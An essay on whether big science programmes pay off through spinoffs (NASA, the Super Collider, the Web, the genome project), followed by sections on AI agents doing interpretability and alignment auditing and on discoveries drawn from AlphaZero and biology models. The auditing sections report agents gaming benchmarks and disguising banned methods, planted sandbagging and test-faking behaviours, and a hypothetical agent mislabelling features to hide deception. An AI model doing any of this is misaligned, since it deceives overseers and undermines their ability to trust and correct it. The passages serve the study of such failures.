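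In the 1970s, NASA's supporters could cite a 1971 study by the Midwest Research Institute, which concluded that the $29 billion NASA spent from 1959 to 1969 would return $207 billion by 1987, or about 7 to 1. According to Hertzfeld's *Measuring the Economic Impact of Federal Research and Development Investment*, the institute took the growth in American productivity, subtracted what it could attribute to capital, labour, education and similar causes, and credited the rest to research. It then assumed that NASA's research was as productive as everyone else's. The ratio was therefore not evidence about NASA in particular, since the same method would have given any agency the same ratio, whatever it had discovered.

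Evans (1976), in *The Economic Impact of NASA R&D Spending*, tried to separate NASA from other research. His firm, Chase Econometrics, fitted an equation to American data for 1960 to 1974:

$$\gamma=\text{constant}+0.426\sum_i A_i N_{-i}+0.074\sum_i A_i O_{-i}+0.031\,M-0.157\,C$$

Here γ is the yearly rate of technological progress. *N* is NASA's research spending as a share of gross national product (GNP), and *O* is all other research spending. The weights *A*<sub>i</sub> spread the effect of each year's spending over later years, peaking after five years. *M* and *C* adjust for the mix of industries and for how close the economy was to full capacity.

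The first two coefficients imply that a dollar of NASA research raised productivity almost six times as much as a dollar of other research. This is hard to believe, because NASA estimated that it spent only about 9% of its budget on basic research and the rest on development.

On these figures, an extra $1 billion for NASA in 1975 would raise GNP by $0.26 billion in 1979, and by growing amounts until the gain levelled off at $4.26 billion a year in 1984. Evans put the rate of return at 43%. If NASA instead got the extra billion every year, the gains from successive years would add up, and in 1984 they would come to

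$$4.26+3.74+2.88+1.90+0.96+0.26=14.00$$

Hertzfeld reports a ratio of 14 to 1 for this study, which seems to compare that $14 billion with a single year's spending. But NASA would have spent an extra $10 billion by 1984. The gains over the decade total about $34 billion, or 3.4 to 1, although they would continue after 1984. Evans then put the productivity gains into a model of the whole economy, which raised the gain for 1984 to $23 billion.

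Senator William Proxmire asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, to check the study. In *NASA Report May Overstate the Economic Benefits of Research and Development Spending* (1977), the GAO called the study useful exploratory research but said it didn't convincingly prove that the benefits were as large as stated. Hertzfeld says the auditors found the equation very unstable.

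There were good reasons for this. Chase had only 15 years of data, tried about 60 versions of the equation and chose the one that seemed best. If NASA's research had no effect at all, and the 60 versions were independent tests at the usual 5% level, there would be a 95% chance that at least one would show a statistically significant effect. The versions overlapped, so the real chance was lower, but a false positive was still a danger. When Chase repeated the work in 1980 with more data and corrected variables, the effect of NASA's spending was not statistically different from zero.

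The US Bureau of Labor Statistics looked at individual industries and found that NASA's research had a positive coefficient in 3, a negative one in 33, and no clear effect in 16.

NASA's research may still have benefited the economy. It made up about 0.25% of GNP, less than the error in measuring GNP, so this kind of study might have missed even an excellent return.

### Integrated circuits

Studying one technology at a time is easier. In 1975 the consulting firm Mathematica looked at four that NASA had helped to develop: integrated circuits, gas turbines, insulation for very cold liquids, and a computer program for analysing structures. It estimated how much sooner companies had introduced and used them because of NASA's requirements, and credited NASA only with the value of the time gained. According to Hertzfeld, this came to $7 billion over ten years, more than twice NASA's budget for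 1975.

Integrated circuits are the most interesting of the four because NASA clearly didn't invent them. Engineers at Texas Instruments and Fairchild did, in 1958 and 1959. NASA contributed by buying them when they were expensive and unproven. Apollo's guidance computer had to be small and light, and in the summer of 1963 its prototypes used about 60% of the chips made in America. Large orders gave manufacturers practice at making reliable chips. The average price fell from about $50 in 1962 to little more than $2 in 1968, by which time most customers were private.

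But the Air Force was also buying integrated circuits in bulk for its Minuteman II missile, so the price would probably have fallen without Apollo, only later. The important question is how much later, and Mathematica tried to answer it.

Even so, we can't judge from the $7 billion whether the space programme was worth its cost. Mathematica picked four successes and didn't calculate what NASA had spent on them, let alone on technologies that failed. A 1977 study by Mathtech did include costs, but only those of adapting nine NASA inventions and passing them on to companies. The benefits ranged from 3 times those costs for research on how railway tracks and trains interact to 340 times for a zinc-rich coating.

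Mathtech left out the cost of the original research because the government would have paid for it anyway to explore space. That is reasonable for deciding whether to run an office that helps companies use NASA's inventions, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to fund the space programme. Suppose a mission costs $1 billion, and NASA spends another $1 million turning one of its inventions into a medical device worth $41 million. The return on the office's spending is 41 to 1, but the device is worth about 4% of what the mission cost.

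### The Moonshot study

*Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2025), which uses data from 1947 to 1992, avoids some of these problems. NASA may have given contracts to places that were going to grow anyway, so Kantor and Whalley used declassified CIA documents on Soviet space technology to identify the American industries and counties best placed to compete with it. These places got extra research money because of what the Soviet Union was doing, so their growth is better evidence of what the money achieved.

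Space-related manufacturing grew where NASA's contractors did research, with production, employment and investment all rising. Some of this growth could have come at the expense of other places, because a county can attract workers from elsewhere without the country gaining anything. Kantor and Whalley found that migration mattered, but not enough to make the national effect differ from the local one, and both effects were modest. In an interview with Florida State University (2026), Kantor said the economic outcomes were "far more targeted and mission-driven than people often assume".

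This is much better evidence than the ratios from the 1970s, but it covers only manufacturing, so it would miss most of the value of a better weather forecast, for example. It also doesn't rule out that a few inventions were worth a great deal to people who never worked for a NASA contractor.

### Particle physics without the spinoffs

Robert Wilson refused to make the spinoff argument when he asked Congress in April 1969 for money to build what became Fermilab. Senator John Pastore asked whether the accelerator would help the country compete with the Russians. According to Fermilab's *Some Words of Wilson*, Wilson answered that it would help only in the long run, through "a developing technology". Otherwise, he said, the new knowledge belonged with painting, sculpture and poetry, and had nothing to do with defending the country "except to make it worth defending".

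In the 1980s, physicists asked Congress, which had paid for Fermilab, to fund a far larger machine, the Superconducting Super Collider in Texas. The Congressional Research Service's *Superconducting Super Collider* (1987) noted that even supporters admitted it might bring no immediate commercial or military benefits. As the price rose, some supporters began to promise more. Roy Schwitters, the project's director, told senators in 1989 that building it would help computing, magnets and medical imaging. The cosmologist George Smoot told them that nobody can predict what research will lead to, and gave the example of cataract patients he had shared a plane with, who were travelling to America for laser surgery.

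Other supporters of the collider disliked the spinoff argument. Leon Lederman, a Nobel laureate and former director of Fermilab, told the same hearing as Smoot that spinoffs would be a crazy reason to build it. He thought people should build it because they wanted to know how the world works.

Philip Anderson, a Nobel laureate who studied solids and liquids, testified against the project. He denied that particle physics was the only fundamental kind of physics, and wanted Congress to ask what the field contributed to other sciences and technology in return for its funding. He thought open-ended research on solids would produce more useful results for the same price. He also complained about grants that demanded specific short-term results, so he wasn't asking for work aimed directly at products. He argued that some kinds of basic research were more likely than others to produce surprises.

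### Who invented the magnets

The worst dispute was over magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). Most MRI scanners need superconducting magnets, as did the collider. A Fermilab publication claimed that the magnet technology for MRI "came from particle physics research". In *Supermagnets*, a letter to *APS News*, Berlincourt replies that the credit belongs to four researchers at Bell Telephone Laboratories, who published their results in 1961. High-energy physicists did little work on such magnets until others had shown that they were practical. Berlincourt still praises Fermilab for using them on a scale nobody had tried before.

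Peter Woit's blog post *Anderson 90th* quotes Anderson's account of following Steven Weinberg, a particle physicist who had spoken for the collider, out of a hearing. A senator stopped Weinberg and thanked him warmly for his part in developing MRI, which had helped a relative. Anderson, who had done much of the basic research behind the magnets with close friends, found this "a bitter pill". A commenter under the post quotes Nicolaas Bloembergen, another Nobel laureate, who wrote that MRI would be doing fine "even if Fermilab had never existed".

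MRI relies on the magnetic resonance that Bloch and Purcell discovered through basic physics research with no practical aim. But they worked on a small scale, so their example supports Alvin Weinberg's advice to fund many cheap projects and doesn't help justify an accelerator that costs billions.

Particle physics has better examples. Another commenter mentions light sources, which are accelerators that produce intense X-rays for studying proteins and materials. Particle physicists developed the machines, and several light sources stand on the sites of former particle physics laboratories. Scientists in many other fields rely on light sources.

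Congress cancelled the collider in October 1993, after the project had spent more than $2 billion. The American Institute of Physics' *Looking Back* (1993) lists the rising cost among the main reasons. The Cold War had also ended and Congress wanted to cut the deficit, so the cancellation doesn't show that Wilson's argument works and the spinoff argument doesn't. But false claims did annoy physicists who might otherwise have kept quiet.

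The cancellation also poses a problem for the argument that the money would do more good elsewhere. Woit recalls having to tell mathematicians that the cancellation would mean less money for science, not more for mathematics. If he was right, Anderson's comparison showed how Congress should have spent the money but not how it would spend it. A funder who controls the whole budget can choose the better option, but a scientist who helps defeat a rival project may gain no funding.

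### The World Wide Web

The World Wide Web is the hardest case for critics of the spinoff argument. Tim Berners-Lee proposed it in 1989 while working at CERN, where thousands of physicists from many countries used incompatible computers. People often left after a couple of years, taking much of their knowledge of the laboratory's projects with them. Berners-Lee wanted a system of linked documents that anyone there could read and add to. By the end of 1990 he had written the first browser and server.

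The advice to fund spinoffs directly works poorly for the World Wide Web, because no government was looking for one in 1989. The Web's value was also very large relative to CERN's budget, which was roughly a billion Swiss francs a year. If the Web arrived one year earlier because of CERN, and that year was worth 20 billion francs to the world, the gain would have covered two decades of CERN's budget.

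One reply is that the Web needed a large international organisation with an information problem and a programmer whose managers let him work on it, rather than any of CERN's discoveries about particles, and that other places had both. The idea of linked documents went back to the 1960s, the internet already existed, and in 1991 the University of Minnesota released Gopher, a rival system for finding information online. Even without CERN, something like the Web would probably have appeared within a few years.

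If the Web had been invented elsewhere, it might not have been free. In early 1993 the University of Minnesota announced that it would charge some users of Gopher, and many people lost interest in the system. That April, CERN put the Web's software in the public domain. CERN had no plans to sell software, whereas a company might have tried to keep control of such a valuable invention. Some of the credit therefore belongs to the kind of institution CERN was, even if other programmers would soon have had the same idea.

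A larger problem is that the Web is one case, which people chose because it turned out so well. CERN was founded in 1954 and has produced nothing else nearly as valuable to the public. One success in seventy years is too little evidence to argue for the next accelerator. For that, we would have to know how often big physics laboratories produce such things, and whether computer science departments would do so more often with the same money.

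### The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003, has the highest estimated return of the three cases. In 2011 the research organisation Battelle estimated that the project had returned $141 to the American economy for every federal dollar spent. President Obama used the figure, rounded to $140, in his 2013 State of the Union address.

Battelle got this number by dividing $796 billion of economic activity between 1988 and 2010 by the project's cost, $5.6 billion in 2010 dollars. The $796 billion covers the project itself, later genetic research, the genomics industry and its suppliers, and the spending of everyone they employed. The $5.6 billion leaves out what governments and companies paid for all the later work. If a company spent $100 million on a genetic test that nobody bought, its spending would raise the ratio.

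Economists object that this treats costs as benefits, and that the people employed in genomics would otherwise have been doing something else. Hertzfeld made the same point about space in the 1980s, noting that the jobs and income from NASA's spending were much like those from any other government spending. A useful estimate would leave out such effects and measure what patients and researchers gained that they would otherwise have gained later or not at all.

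That is difficult because others also wanted to sequence the genome. The company Celera started in 1998 and planned to finish within three years. By then the public project's main contribution may have been free access, because it posted its data online within a day or so, while Celera planned to charge for access to some of its data.

The Human Genome Project is worth admiring because its main products were intended, not because of Battelle's ratio. Early on, it produced maps of the chromosomes, which helped researchers looking for the genes behind inherited diseases. It also developed faster and cheaper sequencing, which it needed for its own work and which other geneticists could use too. A laboratory interested in one gene could start work as soon as the project had sequenced that part of the genome.

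A partly finished genome is therefore very useful, while a partly built collider is not, as the abandoned tunnels in Texas show. The same distinction applies to spinoffs. A programme has to make intermediate products, such as chromosome maps, to reach its goal. Its supporters can say in advance what these will be and roughly when they will arrive, and critics can check whether they did. An accidental product, like the Web, may be far more valuable, but nobody can schedule it or check progress towards it.

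The advice to fund the spinoff directly also works differently for intermediate products such as chromosome maps, because anyone who wanted the maps would have had to do much of the genome project's work anyway. It is more useful to ask how much of the genome to sequence. Before the project began, some biologists wanted to sequence only the genes, since the parts that code for proteins make up less than 2% of the genome. This would have been cheaper and would have provided many of the medical benefits. But most of the common genetic differences that researchers have since linked to disease lie outside those parts, so sequencing the rest was useful in a way these biologists hadn't expected.

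### When spinoffs were real and additional

The spinoff argument is strongest where a programme needed a technology before most others did. Apollo needed small, reliable computers before most businesses did, and was willing to pay $50 for a chip. Particle physicists needed powerful accelerators when nobody else had a reason to build them. The MRI case is weaker because Bell Laboratories had practical magnets before accelerator builders needed them.

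A programme's early need for a technology adds less value when someone else needs it too. The Air Force also needed chips for its missiles, so Apollo deserves less of the credit for making them cheap. Celera was also sequencing the genome, so the public project deserves less of the credit for the sequence. Both programmes probably still brought the benefits sooner, and the public genome project also made its data free.

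Outsiders also had to be able to use the product. CERN gave the Web away and the genome project published its data, but even a freely available invention can take a long time to spread. Among 87 inventions by NASA's contractors that Hertzfeld studied, first commercial use came an average of 5.2 years after first funding. Satellite communications took about 20 years to grow from a demonstration into a mature industry, even though telephone companies already had the customers and engineers. Researchers who promise useful products within five years are promising to be about as fast as NASA's contractors were with the inventions that companies used, and much faster than the satellite industry was.

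Skills may spread more easily than inventions. In 1978 the European Space Agency published a survey of its contractors, who put their benefits at 2.7 times the value of their contracts. The largest share, 34.6%, came from a more skilled workforce. Only about a third of the benefits were in the contractors' space business, partly because contractors could move people to other projects. The contractors estimated their own gains, and the survey didn't measure what the same engineers would have learned on other advanced work, so the true additional benefit was probably smaller.

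Alvin Weinberg's idea of charging basic research to the fields that use it suggests a way to test spinoff claims before the money is spent. If a programme's supporters expect it to help hospitals, they can ask a medical funder to pay part of the cost in return for the results. Geneticists could have passed this test with chromosome maps, because the US National Institutes of Health, a medical funder, paid for much of the genome project. It is harder to imagine a hospital paying for a share of the Super Collider to get a better scanner. The test shows whether the intended users of a promised spinoff would help pay for it, but it can't rule out other valuable results, such as the Web, which nobody foresaw.

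## Interpretability work done by AI agents

The Human Genome Project was able to finish because machines took over most of the sequencing that technicians had done by hand. AI agents, which are language models that can run programs and experiments over many steps, might similarly take over much of the work of reverse-engineering neural networks. That would change how long the research is likely to take and how useful its early results are.

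### How much work there is

Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Each one needs a description, which then has to be tested. If a person could do both in ten minutes, covering every feature would take five million hours, or 2,500 years of full-time work. A team of 150 people, Goodfire's upper estimate for the whole field, would need about 17 years. They would still have to work out how the features interact, and Anthropic has replaced the model several times since finding them.

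Auditors have the same problem, because according to Anthropic a model might do far more things than researchers can test by hand. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that safety research in general has far more exciting directions than people to pursue them. Their agents outperformed human researchers on one open safety problem, which is how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

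### Describing a neuron automatically

OpenAI researchers published the basic method in May 2023. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2, a much older model. In an invented example, a neuron has an activation of 10 on the words "goal" and "penalty", and 0 on "racket", "bread" and "Tuesday". With a later addition, testing by intervention, the full loop has five steps:

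1. **Propose.** GPT-4 reads passages that activate the neuron, along with the neuron's activation at each token, and writes a short explanation, such as "words about sport".
2. **Predict.** GPT-4 then sees only the explanation and some text, and estimates the neuron's activation at each token. Here it predicts 10 for "goal", "penalty" and "racket", and 0 for the other two words.
3. **Score.** An ordinary program calculates the correlation between the predictions and the real activations.
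4. **Intervene.** Researchers change the neuron's activation inside the model and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies.
5. **Revise.** GPT-4 thinks of possible counterexamples, such as sentences about tennis, sees how the neuron responds to them, and rewrites the explanation.

With predictions *s*<sub>i</sub> and real activations *a*<sub>i</sub>, the score is

$$\text{score}=\frac{\sum_i(s_i-\bar s)(a_i-\bar a)}{\sqrt{\sum_i(s_i-\bar s)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i(a_i-\bar a)^2}}$$

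"Words about sport" scores 0.67 on the five words, because it is wrong about "racket". The revised explanation, "words about football", scores 1.

Real neurons were much harder to explain. OpenAI said that the vast majority of GPT-4's explanations scored poorly, and that people wrote better ones. Scores improved when GPT-4 revised its explanations, when a more capable model wrote them, and when researchers changed the design of the model they were explaining. Researchers have since applied the same method to SAE features instead of single neurons.

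A good score also doesn't show that the model uses a neuron in the way the explanation suggests. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether the neurons in OpenAI's explanations were active on all the text that refers to the given concept and on nothing else, and whether changing them affected how the model handled that concept. Even the explanations with the highest confidence had high error rates, and changing the neurons had little or no effect.

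Leo Gao was one of OpenAI's authors in 2023, and the strict test of explanations he now favours extends the same method.

### From descriptions to experiments

In 2024, Shaham and colleagues at MIT introduced MAIA, the Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent, which can choose its own experiments, whereas GPT-4 followed a fixed procedure. MAIA studies image models, and can create a picture, edit one detail and check whether a neuron's response changes. Its descriptions of neurons were about as good as those of human experts, including for synthetic neurons whose correct descriptions the researchers already knew.

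In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez proposes an agent that would also repair models. For example, a doctor who disagreed with an AI's diagnosis could ask what had led to it and correct a mistaken assumption. The agent would then find the responsible features, compare several ways of editing the model, and check for side effects. This is a research agenda, and nobody has built the whole system yet.

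### Agents as auditors

In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* introduced three agents for finding faults in models. One designs tests for a behaviour that a researcher specifies, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from those without it. Another holds hundreds of conversations with a model to look for worrying behaviour. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, though a person had to review the many transcripts it flagged.

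The third agent investigates one model in depth using chat, searches of the training data and interpretability tools. It solved the hidden-objective audit 13% of the time, and often failed because it fixated on an early idea. When Anthropic ran many copies and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Four independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, would include at least one success 43% of the time, so the extra attempts alone could explain the improvement.

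Anthropic found that the interpretability tools and the training-data search were key to winning. However, the researchers had used this audit while developing the agent, so it may have done better than it would on a new model. A commenter under the announcement was most worried that all three agents missed two of the more dangerous planted behaviours: deliberately doing poor research and writing code that only passes specific tests.

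Agents can repeat an audit hundreds of times, which people can't do once they know the answer. *AuditBench* uses this to compare tools on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. The auditor is an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens, then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeds if any of them is right. *AuditBench* runs the agent 16 times for each combination of model and tools.

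The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time when it could only chat with the model. Letting it also have the model continue plain text outside the chat format made no difference, partly because the agent never used this tool in two thirds of the runs. But when a second model wrote a varied set of texts and ran them all automatically, the success rate rose to 58%, the best result for any tool.

Tools that read or change activations gave mixed results. SAE features helped the agent discover that one model was biased against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 without them, but two black-box tools did this in 15 of 16. On models that researchers had trained more thoroughly to keep their secrets, white-box tools lowered the average success rate by nearly four percentage points.

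In separate tests, the output of these tools had often contained useful evidence, but the agent didn't always use it well. For example, SAE features for competitive programming should have pointed it to a model that was faking solutions to coding problems, but it asked generic questions about puzzles and code. Steering a model to be more honest made it report faults it didn't have. The agent wasted time on these, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

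A tool that would help a person may therefore not help this agent. Nobody has given human auditors the same 56 models, so we don't know how much SAE features would help them. The researchers think the gap may narrow as agents become more capable.

### Agents that fix models

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to fix ten faults, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Their paper is titled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The version on Anthropic's blog has a broader claim as its title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

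For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results. They started with a literature survey written by other agents. Each then proposed a training method, described it before seeing any results, and tried it on a small open model, using one chip for about 30 minutes. The agents saw their scores on three to five benchmarks but not the test questions. The overall score was a geometric mean, so a method scored zero unless it improved every benchmark score.

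On a benchmark the agents didn't know about, the best-scoring method beat the untrained model for all ten faults. The improvements also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

The researchers also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the faults. The best agent method beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, and people closed 20%, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people had at most eight hours to write down an idea and couldn't test it, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

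Some of the methods used the models' internals. Steering appeared in 24% of the 1,601 proposals, and agents working on jailbreaks edited the direction in activation space that controls refusal. For sycophancy, 74% of the proposals used steering, including the winner, which steered the model away from agreeing with users and then trained the model to imitate the steered version. In a separate run where the agents couldn't use steering or several other techniques, they closed 18.7% of the gap instead of 26.4%. There was only one run of each kind, so the difference is a rough indication of what steering added.

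These techniques need only a direction, so they draw little on the reverse-engineering programme. The faults also had benchmarks, so agents could make hundreds of attempts without asking a person whether each one had worked. No comparable benchmark exists for a complete explanation of a network.

### Explanations that nobody has checked

An agent might sabotage safety research, but *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could fail even if every agent is trying to help. Much of the work involves fuzzy judgements that are hard to supervise. Agents could make systematic mistakes that neither people nor other agents notice, and developers would then be confident in a model that isn't safe.

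Feature descriptions have some protection against this, because the score measures how well their predictions match real activations, and a made-up description should predict them badly. But a description can score very well and still leave out the part that matters. Suppose a feature is equally active on 1,000 tokens in a large collection of text, 990 in formal letters and 10 in plans to deceive someone. The description "formal letters" would score about 0.995.

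If people checked a random sample of 300 descriptions and found no mistakes, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all the descriptions were wrong. With 30 million features, that still allows up to about 300,000 wrong descriptions. An agent could hide something by mislabelling far fewer. If it mislabelled 1,000 features, a sample of 300 would have only about a 1% chance of including any of them.

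Having a second model check the first helps less if both make the same mistakes. Chen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 both to do the research and to confirm suspected cheating. They found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In others, agents imitated the benchmarks or disguised a banned plan. No cheating attempt became a reported result, but the researchers say the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

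Barez would judge an explanation by whether it helps an expert notice when the model is wrong. This is a better standard than whether the explanation sounds convincing. Researchers could apply it by planting errors and checking whether people who read the explanations catch them, though this test doesn't help with faults that nobody thought to plant.

### Two conclusions about cheap labour

A commenter under *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* thinks ambitious interpretability could succeed in time, partly because AI might be able to do much of the work. On this view, research done now is worth more than it seems because it prepares for a period when research labour is abundant. But one could also conclude that early human work is nearly worthless because agents will soon redo it much faster.

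The second argument is stronger than it may look. Suppose the programme has 30 years of work left at today's pace, and that in five years agents will be able to do all of it 100 times as fast. The agents would then need about 110 days to finish if everyone stopped work now, and about 91 days if people carried on until then, so five years of human research would bring the finish forward by less than three weeks.

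The answer changes if agents can't do everything. Let *W* be the years of work left at today's pace, *f* the share that only people can do, and *k* how much faster agents do the rest. If people and agents take turns, the time needed is

$$\text{time}=fW+\frac{(1-f)W}{k}$$

With *W* at 30 years, *k* at 100 and *f* at 10%, the programme takes about 3.3 years, three of which are human work. If earlier research reduces *f* to 5%, the programme takes about 1.8 years. Research that lets agents do more without people is therefore far more valuable than research that agents would do anyway.

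On these assumptions, labeling a current model's features by hand is probably a waste of time, while finding a reliable way to test explanations may save years. Chen and colleagues show how much the choice of test matters. They had agents improve a model's score on a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it is processing. The best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same fault, it closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−12%). Agents that improve explanations against a single score could fail in the same way.

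The study found mixed evidence on whether agents benefit from earlier human work. Agents that started from an experienced researcher's idea did no better than those that didn't, across 30 runs of each. But all of these agents could read the published research, and they relied on it heavily. For sycophancy, 98% of proposals built on a method that people had published in 2023, and the jailbreak methods used the refusal direction, which interpretability researchers had found. In a test without internet access, agents with a survey of the literature closed 29.4% of the gap, compared with 20.7% for agents without one. Each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs of the same setup differed by more than 8.7 percentage points.

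Cheap labour from AI agents would make the interpretability programme more likely to finish in time, but it would also make the alternative, building safety tools directly, cheaper and more valuable. So far, agents have done best where a benchmark already exists, which favours direct work.

### An experiment to decide between them

Researchers could build networks whose mechanisms they already know and ask agents to explain them. One group of agents would have today's feature dictionaries, circuit-finding software and papers. The other would have the same amount of computing power but only general programming tools. The researchers would measure how many hours of human help each group needed per correct explanation, including time spent finding mistakes. If the second group soon needed as little help as the first, today's human groundwork would have little value for the programme's later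 stages. If it kept needing much more, the groundwork would be worth continuing.

The agents would already have learned about much interpretability research from their training data, so taking away the papers wouldn't fully remove the benefit of earlier human work. A fairer test would use methods that people developed after the training data was collected. Researchers could give these methods to only one group of agents and repeat the comparison with each new generation. If that group's advantage shrank each time, that would be a reason to leave more of the work to later agents.

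## Scientific discoveries from models of proteins, genomes, molecules and games

Interpretability might also teach people about subjects other than AI. A model trained on millions of DNA sequences or chess positions may have learned patterns that no biologist or chess player has noticed, and researchers might be able to extract them. Goodfire expects this to become one of the main ways people do science.

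Results of this kind vary in how much they add. A rediscovery, where the model turns out to contain something people already knew, shows that the method works but adds no new biology. A new hypothesis is worth more, though it may be wrong, because models also learn accidental quirks of their training data. A confirmed discovery is a hypothesis that has held up in an experiment or on independent data.

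### AlphaZero's chess

AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself, without training on human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that probes could still detect many human chess concepts in its activations, so it had rediscovered ideas that people already knew.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people don't have. Probes need labelled examples, so the researchers used AlphaZero's own preferences instead. Before each move, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations and picks the one it rates best. The researchers compared the activations along that continuation with those along a clearly worse one, and looked for a vector *v* that separates them:

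$$\min_v\lVert v\rVert_1\quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+}\ \ge\ v\cdot z_t^{-}\ \text{ for every } t$$

Here *z*<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> and *z*<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup> are the activations after *t* moves of the chosen continuation and the worse one, respectively. In an invented example with two-entry activations, the chosen continuation gives (3, 1) and then (4, 0), while the worse one gives (1, 1) and then (2, 3). The vector (1, 0) works because the first entry is higher in the chosen continuation both times. Keeping *v* small leaves most of its entries at zero, which helps to exclude irrelevant information. Solving for *v* also requires setting a minimum difference, because otherwise a vector of zeros would satisfy every condition.

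To find advanced ideas, the researchers used positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. They also focused on layers where the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned more independent directions than those from grandmasters' games. In one such layer, AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 directions and the grandmasters' games spanned 7,857.

Most of the vectors were useless or represented familiar ideas, so the researchers filtered them twice. First, they checked whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the finished version's move less than 20% of the time in positions illustrating the concept. They trained this student network on some of these positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less, so the improvement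 from the remaining concepts was specific to the positions illustrating them.

The second filter was for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each vector from *k* directions found in human games, then from *k* directions found in AlphaZero's games, and compared the errors:

$$\text{novelty}=\min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{\text{human}}\Big\rVert^2-\min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{\text{AZ}}\Big\rVert^2$$

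The researchers kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions did better for every *k* they tried, which removed another 27.1%. About 17 in every 1,000 original vectors would survive both filters. The novelty score shows that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than a sample of human games, but a few players might still know it.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. They attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's continuations for them, and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody explained the concepts to them in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

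| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it elsewhere, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the defences around Black's king, so White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards, and called one of AlphaZero's ideas "not natural". Schut and colleagues say it isn't clear exactly what the puzzles for this concept have in common.

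Overall, the grandmasters solved 25% of the puzzles before studying AlphaZero's play and 47% afterwards. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, did equally well on 3 and got worse on 2. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but a standard error calculated in the usual way from those 13 results would be at least 0.3. The improvement could still be statistically significant, though the evidence against chance is weaker than the reported error implies.

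The study also had no control group of grandmasters. Studying AlphaZero's moves might have taught the participants only to look for strange moves in general, not any particular concept. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, though they think players this good are less susceptible to it. They could have tested it by giving other grandmasters random positions from AlphaZero's games to study, as they did with the AI students. They call the result a proof of concept, which seems right. David Bau recommends the paper as an example of teaching people what an AI has learned.

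Other chess networks may yield more discoveries. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in deeper layers. The deeper layers may use concepts that people lack, or they may store human concepts in a form that is harder to read.

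### Proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns from such chains much as a chatbot learns from text. *InterPLM* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to one of these models, ESM-2. Some features matched biologists' existing annotations, so they were rediscoveries. Others seemed coherent but matched none, and a language model suggested what they might represent.

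*InterPLM* used the features to fill in missing entries in protein databases and to steer the model as it generated new proteins. It also found possible new motifs, which are short patterns shared by proteins that do similar things. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* explains that a reliable way of finding motifs would be useful because finding them by experiment takes so much work that one standard database listed only about 350 by 2025.

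These motifs are still hypotheses. A feature that matches nothing in a database may correspond to a motif missing from the database, or it may be a pattern with no biological function. Biologists could test this by changing the part of a protein where the feature activates and checking whether the protein still works.

### Virus DNA in bacterial genomes

Goodfire and the Arc Institute trained an SAE on one layer of the genome model Evo 2. According to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), the model represents the boundaries between the parts of a gene that cells keep and the parts they cut out, and the sites where proteins attach to DNA to control genes. It also represents prophages, which are viral DNA inserted into a bacterium's genome.

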